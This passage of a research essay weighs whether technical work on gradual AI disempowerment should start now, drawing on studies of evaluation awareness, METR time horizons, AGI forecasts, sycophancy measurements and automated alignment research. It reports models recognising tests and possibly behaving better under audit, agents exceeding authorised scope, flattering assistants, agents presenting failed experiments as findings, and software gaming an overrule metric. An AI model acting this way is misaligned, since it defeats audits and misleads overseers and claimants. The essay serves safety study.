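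Audits are harder because a language model can give a convincing reason that had little to do with how it reached its answer. Engineers can record what went into a decision and what came out, but researchers have no reliable method for telling whether a stated reason is the real one. Auditors who rely on AI to review complex decisions also need a way to check its work without trusting another similar system. A system with situational awareness might recognize an audit and behave better during it than at other times.

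Regulating general-purpose agents requires specific tools. To enforce a rule about refusals, an inspector would have to find, among millions of emails and file changes, the ones that had the effect of refusing someone. Returning work to people would require the agent to leave unfinished work in a form that a caseworker could take over. Logs and backups help with both, but they don't show which actions amounted to a decision or why the agent left a claim half finished. Regulators would also need some measure of how much several institutions together depend on AI. Providing such a measure is one aim of the Gradual Disempowerment Index.

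These gaps weaken the argument that technical work can wait because governments can regulate later. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI after passing them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Part of that delay was administrative, and much of the work on standards is negotiating details rather than research. But a government could require reliable audits of AI decisions in 2030 only if researchers had developed and tested the methods before then.

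## Whether the capabilities have arrived, and whether the arrival can be seen

Researchers could put off building the missing audit tools until AI systems have situational awareness and long-term planning, but this plan makes sense only if systems still lack these capabilities or if someone will notice when they appear. Tests of both now exist, and they suggest that current models have a good deal of situational awareness, while their capacity for long-term planning depends heavily on the kind of work.

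### Telling a test from real use

One way to test situational awareness is to ask a model about itself, for example whether it can remember a conversation from last week. Another is to show it a record of some work and ask whether the record comes from a test or real use. Researchers call the ability to tell the difference evaluation awareness, and it matters most to anyone auditing a system.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of chats and coding work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each record, they asked the model up to five closed questions, such as whether the conversation seemed to have emerged naturally. They chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that work well on one can do little better than chance on another. Each record's score was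 the share of answers that pointed to a test.

They summarise the results with AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test record a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. The newest model in each company's family did best, and OpenAI's models rose from 0.78 to 0.80 to 0.83. Comparisons between companies are less reliable, because every model rated records written by Claude as more like real use, and Li and colleagues could only partly correct for this.

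Models can also write, unprompted, that they may be being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Li and colleagues cite another rise, from 20% to 80%, in the system card (the developer's published report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figures come from different tests, so the second model wasn't necessarily more aware. Both probably understate the ability, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

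A model can recognize a test without behaving differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models, in which detection, behavior and how far researchers could control either of them often varied separately. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers changed how models behaved on safety tests by altering the internal signals linked to awareness. A high detection score therefore shows only that a model could cheat.

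Imperfect recognition would be enough to ruin an audit. Suppose the welfare agency's system spots 80% of the fake claims that auditors plant and mistakes 20% of real claims for fakes, which is close to the accuracy of the best models in the benchmark. If the system treated every suspected fake fairly and all other claims unfairly, the auditors would find unfair treatment in 20% of their planted claims, but the system would be treating 80% of real claims unfairly. Making the fakes look more like ordinary paperwork may not help for long. The title of *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) indicates that larger models rely less on a prompt's format and more on its context.

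Nobody has shown that benefits software behaves like this. But models can already tell tests from real use, so a funder who had promised to start work at that point would be late.

### How METR measures long tasks

Long-term planning is harder to test, because a test that lasts for months is expensive. The best-known substitute, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then attempts each task six times.

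METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If a task takes people a time *t*, the predicted chance that the system succeeds is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *b* were 1 (an invented value) and *h* were 12 hours, the system would succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

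*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced METR's measure, estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. Most of the series below comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
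| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The last two values are much less certain than the rest. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks the model can't do, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview to the chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

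The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous blogger, reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026) to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both look like the same tenfold increase on the chart.

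### From software tasks to running an agency

A horizon of 16 hours describes how difficult a task is, not how long an AI system can pursue a goal. AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't mean that a system can do whatever a person does in two working days, because the tasks are tidier than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that none of them involves other agents and few penalize mistakes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliability. Software that prepares an agency's budgets, for example, would have to be right far more than half the time.

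METR has since tried to include messier work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

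Developers have also begun to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete real research tasks by themselves. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code. So the 50% horizon at OpenAI was still only two or three hours in October, several months after METR had measured at least 16 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasters have badly overestimated current AI, and that the gap is growing. The two measures are far apart, as he says, but success at OpenAI roughly doubled in seven months, which gives little reason to expect a long wait.

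Neither measure covers plans that unfold over years, such as halving the agency's costs. A closer test would have an agent run a simulated agency for several simulated years. The agent would have to train recruits in the first year to have experienced caseworkers in the fourth, and could lose most of its score through one early mistake. (Real agents don't have to plan for years to cause trouble: in 2026, several went beyond their authorised scope while developers were testing them.)

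### Forecasts of AGI

If people can't be sure how capable today's systems are, they might instead estimate when AGI will arrive and start work a few years before then. But forecasters disagree by decades, partly because they are forecasting different things.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers so good that a company would rather have them alone than the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027 |
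| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks | Plausible by 2030 |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years |

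The first two forecasts come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) and assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The third comes from Shah and colleagues, who call it plausible without giving a probability. Zvi Mowshowitz also expects rapid progress in *Quickly, There's No Time*, but he puts the chance that the AI Futures Project's superhuman researcher arrives in 2027 at a little below 50%.

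The most recent forecasts changed a lot within a few weeks, mainly because of a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues had published a forecast less than three months earlier, and even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of progress as fast as the report implied. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* in February 2026 that the software engineering forecasts she had made on 14 January already felt much too conservative.

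Christiano, whose 2019 post described a slow failure, now worries about a very fast one. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as seeing a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. It calls such extreme predictions outliers even among people who fear AI takeover, most of whom expect such dangers to be a few years away.

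A start date that depends on these forecasts could move by several years within a few months. The forecasts are also little help in predicting when a welfare agency will replace its caseworkers with AI. But if the shortest forecasts are right, researchers will have very little time during the early stages of gradual failure, and a five-year project that starts now will finish too late.

### Designing a trigger

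Since both capabilities develop gradually, a plan to wait needs a stated threshold, someone to measure whether it has been reached, and a response people have committed to in advance. AI companies already have something similar for other risks. DeepMind links dangerous capabilities to scores on specific tests, and Shah and colleagues want developers to forecast when a model will reach those scores so they can prepare safeguards in time.

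Anthropic's experience shows that it can be hard to tell whether a capability has arrived, even when the threshold is well defined. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August 2026 it said it didn't believe it had reached the threshold and invited METR to check. After 11 weeks there, METR estimated a speed-up of about 2, but thought it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Cotra's reading that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

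Anthropic had a threshold, an outside measurer and a planned response, but people could still dispute whether the response was due. Outsiders couldn't judge, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most convincing. Mother Jones also reports criticism that METR can't be a real check on a company whose cooperation it relies on. A good trigger would therefore include a rule for what happens when the threshold falls inside the range of uncertainty, and would give the measurer a legal right to the data.

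The threshold also has to be low enough to leave time for the work. Suppose the agency wants defences against hidden plans by the time agents can do half of all tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours, and the research takes two years. If horizons double every four months, they double six times in two years, so the work must start when the horizon is 160/64 = 2.5 hours. If they double every seven months, it can wait until the horizon is about 15 hours. On METR's tasks, models passed 2.5 hours in 2025 and have probably passed 15. On OpenAI's research tasks, they are only at around 2.5 hours. At the faster pace, a five-year project would have had to start when the horizon was 18 seconds, which is shorter than GPT-3.5's.

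This calculation assumes a steady trend and a guessed threshold. Measurement errors have a fairly small effect. If the true horizon is 2.3 times the measured one, a two-year project starts about five months late at the faster pace. The choice of tasks matters much more, since METR's software tasks and OpenAI's daily work give very different answers. The one-month threshold is also doubtful. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried to work out which horizon would let a company do without its human programmers, and concluded that perhaps no finite horizon would.

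A trigger for the welfare agency could combine three signals, any one of which would be enough. The thresholds here are only illustrations.

| Signal | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | The system can distinguish planted claims from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 | Auditors stop relying on planted claims alone, and researchers develop audits that use real ones |
| Long-term planning | Agents complete half of the 2.5-hour tasks in a simulated agency | Researchers start the two-year project on hidden plans |
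| Dependence | Caseworkers overrule fewer than 2% of recommendations, or more of them leave than join for two years running | The agency trains more caseworkers, and researchers build tools for checking fully automated decisions |

A national audit office could run the tests every six months, funded by parliament rather than by the ministry or the software company. Parliament would set aside the research budget in advance and release it as soon as the office's range of estimates included a threshold. The minister could stop the payment only by publishing reasons. If the company refused access, the office would treat the threshold as crossed.

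None of this would stop a government that was determined to delay, as the EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI, but the minister would have to delay in public. A false alarm would do fairly little harm, since it would mean that a few researchers started work too early.

The third signal is the most important for gradual failure, because it would work even if the first two capabilities turned out not to matter.

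### Gradual failure without either capability

A simple program could lead the agency to send letters that discourage appeals. The agency sends 60,000 refusals a year, and 20% of the recipients appeal. Each year, the program tries ten wordings on random groups of claimants and keeps the one that leads to the fewest appeals. It has no self-awareness and does no planning. If each round reduces appeals by a tenth, they fall from 12,000 a year to about 7,100 after five rounds. If 40% of the missing appeals would have succeeded, nearly 2,000 people a year lose money they were entitled to, while the ministry sees complaints fall.

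Flattering assistants can arise in much the same way. If developers train a model on people's ratings, and people rate agreement highly, the model learns to agree, even if it can't detect when it is being tested. If a minister asks such an assistant whether the agency is treating claimants well, it may say yes, and each official who asks will become a little more confident that the agency is.

Replacing caseworkers doesn't require long plans either. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could easily divide them up. The agency's 200,000 claims are separate in the same way, and a caseworker who handles 500 a year spends about three or four hours on each. Software could therefore take over all of them without doing a task longer than an afternoon. It would have to be far more reliable than a 50% horizon implies, but being reliable on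 short tasks doesn't require long plans.

People who want to wait can reply that these harms are still small and reversible. The agency could go back to its old letter tomorrow, a developer can retrain a flattering model, and the minister can ask someone else. The examples show how people might lose influence, but they don't measure how much people have lost. A better version of this reply is that gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues define it, requires AI to replace people in almost every role, and many roles consist of projects that last for months or years. AI that can't plan over long periods can't run a ministry or build a company, so people would keep those jobs and the influence that comes with them.

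That is a good reason to think the final stage needs long-term planning, at least as a skill. Software that competently managed a ministry for ten years would displace its managers even if it did exactly what they asked, so the AI need not be scheming. Situational awareness seems less necessary at any stage, and matters mainly because it can make audits misleading.

The reply works less well for the early stages, because some harms stay reversible for longer than others. An old letter can stay on file for twenty years, but caseworkers retire or forget how to judge claims. The agency needs those caseworkers to tell whether the letters are doing any harm. Software with neither capability could leave the agency without enough skilled caseworkers while everyone was waiting for a model that could plan.

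## Whether technical work done early keeps its value

Researchers who start now will study software that the welfare agency is likely to replace several times before a gradual failure gets far. Their work is worth doing early only if some of it still applies to the later systems and AI couldn't produce the same results later with much less effort. People who want to wait doubt that either condition holds, and they are right about some kinds of work.

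### The work itself

Kulveit and colleagues sort possible responses to gradual disempowerment into four groups: measuring it, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and working out how a civilisation of people and AI systems could keep serving human interests. Much of this is up to legislators and voters, and they admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Still, their proposals and more recent research agendas include at least four kinds of technical work.

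One kind of technical work is measuring how much influence people have and how far they rely on AI. Kulveit and colleagues would track AI's share of the economy, counted separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. They would also track the complexity of new laws, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. It is hard to tell helpful uses of AI from harmful ones. A survey would count both a caseworker who uses software to find a missing letter and one who can no longer decide a claim without it as users, although the second has lost an ability. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment and suggests long-term studies that might detect it before the worst effects.

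Researchers can also try to reduce flattery and manipulation by models. They can change training methods so that models stop agreeing with users just because users like being agreed with. They can test how well models sway people's emotions or invent new ideologies, which few existing tests cover.

A third task is helping people supervise work they can't easily judge, such as a refusal that rests on a hundred pages of medical evidence. Researchers call this scalable oversight.

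Finally, engineers could build AI advisers, or delegates, that represent a person faithfully and work fast enough to keep up with other AI systems. They would serve what people want after reflection, which may differ from what pleases them today. *Who's in Charge?* suggests training assistants on how users fare in the long run and having them check in with users from time to time.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

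*Who's in Charge?* is also the largest attempt so far to measure something like disempowerment in actual AI use. Mrinank Sharma and three co-authors, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for three kinds of harm, in which a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Since a transcript seldom shows what a person values, they mostly rated the potential for harm rather than harm itself.

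A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of its ratings were within one level, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

About 0.076% of conversations, or one in 1,300, had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, most often because Claude enthusiastically confirmed what the user already thought. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe cases of users handing over moral judgement or personal decisions were rarer, though each kind occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations.

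Some transcripts showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and immediately regretting it. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking advice don't always come back to say so.

Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. The low rate for software development is reassuring about flattery but much less so about gradual failure, because a programmer who hands all her work to Claude, and believes nothing false as a result, doesn't count as disempowered. Nor does someone who loses a skill, unless they need it to see the world accurately or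 act on their values. (The paper's example is forgetting how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS.) Sharma and his co-authors say that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the harms they measured.

Other researchers measure reliance more directly. According to *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), overreliance is fairly clear when a chatbot gives information or advice, because it means accepting a wrong or harmful answer. The welfare agency could test for this by adding wrong recommendations to a caseworker's queue and counting how many the caseworker approves. Emotional reliance has no equivalent criterion, so researchers have to look for patterns such as compulsive use. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) presents a dataset that links what users do in a conversation to how much they over-rely on the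 model, and identifies five patterns of behavior that indicate overreliance. This work could be a first step towards software that detects overreliance as it happens.

Much of this work should carry over to later systems. Sharma and his co-authors published their rating instructions, so anyone with access to another chatbot's conversations can use them, but should check the ratings against human judgement again.

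Measurements are harder to replace. When Sharma and his co-authors looked for a trend, they had to use more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had chosen to rate, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. Moderate and severe potential for harm became more common over that year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. But they couldn't tell whether the conversations had changed or only the kind of people who rate them. A random sample from each month would have answered that question, but nobody can collect one now.

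### What became of two earlier ideas

In 2017, before today's chatbots existed, Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on human preferences. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or a computer game and asked which clip was better. They trained a model on the answers to predict which behavior people would prefer, and then trained the AI system to behave that way. Developers later used the same method to make language models helpful. *Who's in Charge?* describes human feedback as still central to training, even though developers have since added other methods.

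So this early work carried over to systems that were very different from the originals. It also led to flattery, a side effect of learning from people's ratings. Among the conversations that Claude's users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were rated positively more often than average. Sharma and his co-authors also tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answer it scored highest from as many as 32 barely changed how common disempowering answers were, so the preference model was neither encouraging Claude to disempower people nor discouraging it.

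The 2017 method probably spread partly because it made products better, which gave companies a reason to pay for it. They would not have that reason to pay for a method that only keeps caseworkers' skills from fading.

Work on scalable oversight has had less success. In 2018 researchers proposed several ways to supervise AI on tasks too hard for people to judge directly. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides who won. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling use AI to help people with parts of a hard task, so that they can train more capable systems. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) find it unclear whether any of these proposals works for research tasks that have no clear standard of success. Even when such a task is broken into smaller questions, experts may still disagree about some of the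 answers. The methods also lack a good way to combine answers that could all be wrong for the same reason. Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's four authors, was also the lead author of the debate proposal.

Debate is still unproven after eight years, but it may be too early to call the work on it a waste. Nobody could test debate properly until AI systems could argue well, and Bowkis and colleagues still count scalable oversight, which includes debate, as one of the two leading approaches.

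Two examples chosen with hindsight can't show how often early research pays off, but they do suggest one reason for the difference between them. Christiano's group could try their method immediately because simple systems already had the problem of learning what people want. The 2018 proposals were meant for AI whose work people couldn't judge, and little such AI existed to experiment on. By this standard, flattery is a good subject for early work, since current models already flatter people, but an economy without human workers is a poor one because none exists yet to study.

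Early research can also keep its value by shaping what others do. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, point out that a good benchmark can turn a vague worry into a problem that many researchers work on, and that finding a dead end saves others from pursuing it. They also trace some of the internet's poor security to early protocols whose designers paid little attention to security. Their list of hazards already included a version of gradual failure, which they called "enfeeblement". Benchmarks have since become useful in another way, because AI systems that do research can use them too.

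### AI researchers with a scoreboard

The strongest evidence that some work can wait comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten common faults in language models, including flattery, deception and making up facts.

For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result on three to five public benchmarks, using the formula

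share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

where 1 is a perfect score. A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. The program combined the benchmarks by multiplying the shares and taking the appropriate root (the geometric mean), so a method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero overall. The agents never saw the test questions, and the program rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

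The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents didn't know about, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average. The researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of about 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

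In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 raised that model's score on an audit of all ten faults to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This offers some support for Davidson's hope that each generation of AI will align the next, but only for faults that people already know how to measure.

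People who want to wait are probably right about one kind of work, inventing training methods. A researcher who spends a year inventing one that makes models flatter users less may be doing what AI agents could do in two days.

But the agents depended heavily on earlier human research. Nearly all their methods against flattery built on a technique from 2023, and 95% of their methods against power-seeking trained the model on preferences between answers, much as the 2017 work had done. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature review from the flattery experiment, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%, although each version was run only once. The agents also needed human-made benchmarks to optimise. If nobody works on a problem early, later AI will have less to build on.

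### The same model without one

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days to write a paper, with $3,000 for its own running costs and further money for experiments. The human researchers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

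Both papers were rejected, one with a score of 2 out of 6 and the other with a 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their initial hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but their judgement was much worse. They abandoned good ideas after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of starting again. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same problems.

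The study was very small, and the graders knew AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Better models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. The weakness might also be temporary. An AI reviewer that the agents consulted never accepted a draft and noticed many of the flaws the human experts later found. If such reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train better AI researchers. But both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

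The main experiments in both studies used the same model, so a weaker model on the harder task can't explain the difference in results. In one study, the agents could find out from a program within the hour whether they had improved, while in the other they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

Gradual failure is mostly a problem of the second kind. Christiano's worry that AI favors measurable goals may also apply to research on the problem. AI can already find ways to stop a model from agreeing with a false statement. It is much less clear how AI would find out whether a minister's adviser serves the minister's considered interests, or whether caseworkers still have real influence over decisions.

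A bad benchmark could even make things worse. Suppose the agency measures human influence by how often caseworkers overrule the software, and asks AI researchers to raise that number. They could do so by having the software make occasional obvious mistakes, which caseworkers would overrule without becoming any better at judging claims. Chen and colleagues found that methods tuned to a single benchmark didn't work more widely, so the agency would first need people to devise several different measures, and should hide at least one from the AI researchers.

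Bowkis and colleagues give two further reasons to distrust AI research that nobody can score. The first, familiar from the two-basins argument, is that AI that has learned to please evaluators tends to make mistakes they miss. The second is that AI systems with similar training may make the same mistakes. Their paper is about judging whether a new AI system is secretly scheming, but both reasons also apply to gradual failure. For example, AI systems might write ten studies concluding that the agency treats claimants fairly. If all ten rest on the assumption that people who don't appeal are satisfied, together they provide little more evidence than one study would.

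Their most pessimistic argument is that alignment researchers can't rely on trial and error, because releasing one misaligned system could be catastrophic. This applies less well to the welfare agency, which can try a safeguard, see whether it works and try another. But finding out may take years, and someone has to be able to recognise a bad decision.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest practising on tasks that experts can judge and other people can't. Benefit claims would be a good choice, because newcomers could decide them with different kinds of AI help and experienced caseworkers could check the decisions. The lessons about supervising AI might apply to later systems, but researchers can run the experiment only while the agency still has experienced caseworkers.

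### Work that has to come late

Some safety work is impossible to do early. Steven Byrnes, who works on AGI safety, calls it "endgame safety" in *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, meaning the work left until just before, or even after, people start running AGI that could escape their control. For example, engineers should ask what would happen if any given line of an AGI's source code had a bug, but they can't do that until the code exists. Byrnes thinks everyone accepts that such work is necessary. A commenter under his post adds that alignment research needs some progress in AI, because if machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for fifty years, researchers would eventually have run out of things to learn.

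Byrnes rejects the conclusion that researchers should leave most of the work until later. He grants that later researchers will know more about AGI, but expects them to be very short of time, because someone less careful may be about to release a system. Much of the work is also serial in Ord's sense, so extra staff wouldn't speed it up in proportion. Clarifying basic concepts can take years, and convincing others of the results can take years more. New staff need training, and complicated tools need building and testing. Later researchers might also see a fault clearly without knowing how to fix it, or find that they should throw out the whole design and start again when it is too late to do so.

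Byrnes is writing about AGI that gets out of control, and gradual failure has no endgame in that sense. The agency might have a decade to correct its mistakes, so the argument from time pressure is weaker. His points about concepts, persuasion and training are as strong as before, since they don't depend on a sudden end. AI may speed up some of this work, but the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did worst when they had to decide what a question required. Persuasion may be slower still, because caseworkers, claimants and ministers need time to think for themselves before they can agree on what counts as losing influence, however quickly AI can write the arguments.

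Other safety researchers sometimes ask Byrnes how he thinks people will build AGI, because they want to base their work on the answer. He won't tell them, partly because a correct answer could bring AGI closer. He would rather they worked on something else until the answer became public, or made plans for each possibility. Researchers who study the welfare agency can do the same. They don't know whether it will eventually use one general-purpose agent or a hundred small programs, but in either case it would be useful to define what it would mean for caseworkers to have real influence, and to test how people supervise AI. They can build the tool for reading an agent's logs after the agency has chosen an agent.

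## Working out when a unit of effort does most good

In 2014, Ord guessed at the value of early and late work without calculating it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, supplied a calculation in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). He compared safety work that prepares for human-level AI within 20 years with work that prepares for it in 20 to 70 years. Almost everyone thought the later arrival much more likely. But only people working today can prepare for early AI, whereas many others will have time to prepare for late AI.

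### Likelihood divided by effort

Cotton-Barratt starts from the fact that nobody knows how hard the problem is. It might take 10 units of work or 10,000. If the solution is equally likely to lie within any doubling of effort, going from 10 units to 20 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The chance of success then rises with the logarithm of total effort, and one extra unit is worth less the more work other people do. With *p* for the probability of facing the problem, *n* for how relevant today's work will be and *r* for all the work people will have done before they need a solution,

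value of an extra unit = *p* × *n* / *r*

He asked researchers at the institute to estimate each input. In their median answers, early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI as to late AI, and the total work on late AI was ten times the total on early AI. Multiplying these ratios gives 3.3, so by these estimates an extra unit of work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable as one aimed at late AI.

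This calculation assumes that work today doesn't attract any later work. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that effort grows exponentially, and that anyone who adds 1% to all past work on a problem keeps the total 1% higher from then on. The date no longer matters in this model, because with logarithmic returns 1% more work is worth the same however much has already been done. But adding that 1% takes more effort when more work already exists. The median estimate was that people had done three times as much work on late AI, so the ratio became 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, and work on late AI was about 1.5 times as valuable.

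He expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models and concluded only weakly that early AI deserved more attention. In the first model, the ratio ranges from 0.12, using the lowest answer to every question, to 153, using the highest. He also warned that the results depended quite a bit on the assumption of logarithmic returns.

The formula doesn't depend on a hidden adversary or a sudden end, so it also applies to gradual failure. In an appendix, Cotton-Barratt uses it to compare any two risks, which helps answer the objection that there are too few researchers to take any off work on takeover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that gradual failure is a quarter as likely as takeover but receives a twentieth as much work. An extra unit of work on gradual failure would then do five times as much good as one on takeover. The appendix also includes a term for how uncertain people are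 about each problem's difficulty, but this seldom changes the answer by more than a factor of two.

The formula overrates neglected problems because it assigns an extremely high value to the first few units of work, even if nobody knows where to begin. The alignment researcher who couldn't refute Kulveit complained of not knowing where to begin. A funder should therefore count only work that people know how to do.

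### How fast to spend a fund

A funder with a large budget can also save money to spend later, because money left in the bank earns interest. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) calculated the best spending schedule for a single funder who pays for all work on AI risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published the result and partly funded the project.

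Each year the funder spends some money on research and some on influence over AI developers, including through policy, and saves the rest. Research and influence both build up with spending and decay over time. With the values Cook and Corlouer chose, research changes each year by

new research = (spending)^0.3 − 0.03 × (existing research)

Doubling a year's spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research. Influence has even steeper diminishing returns, and half of it disappears in under three years. Research and influence together determine how prepared people are when AGI arrives. The chance of success rises slowly with preparedness at first, then steeply, then slowly again. A computer weights each possible arrival year by its probability and searches for the schedule with the best overall chance of success.

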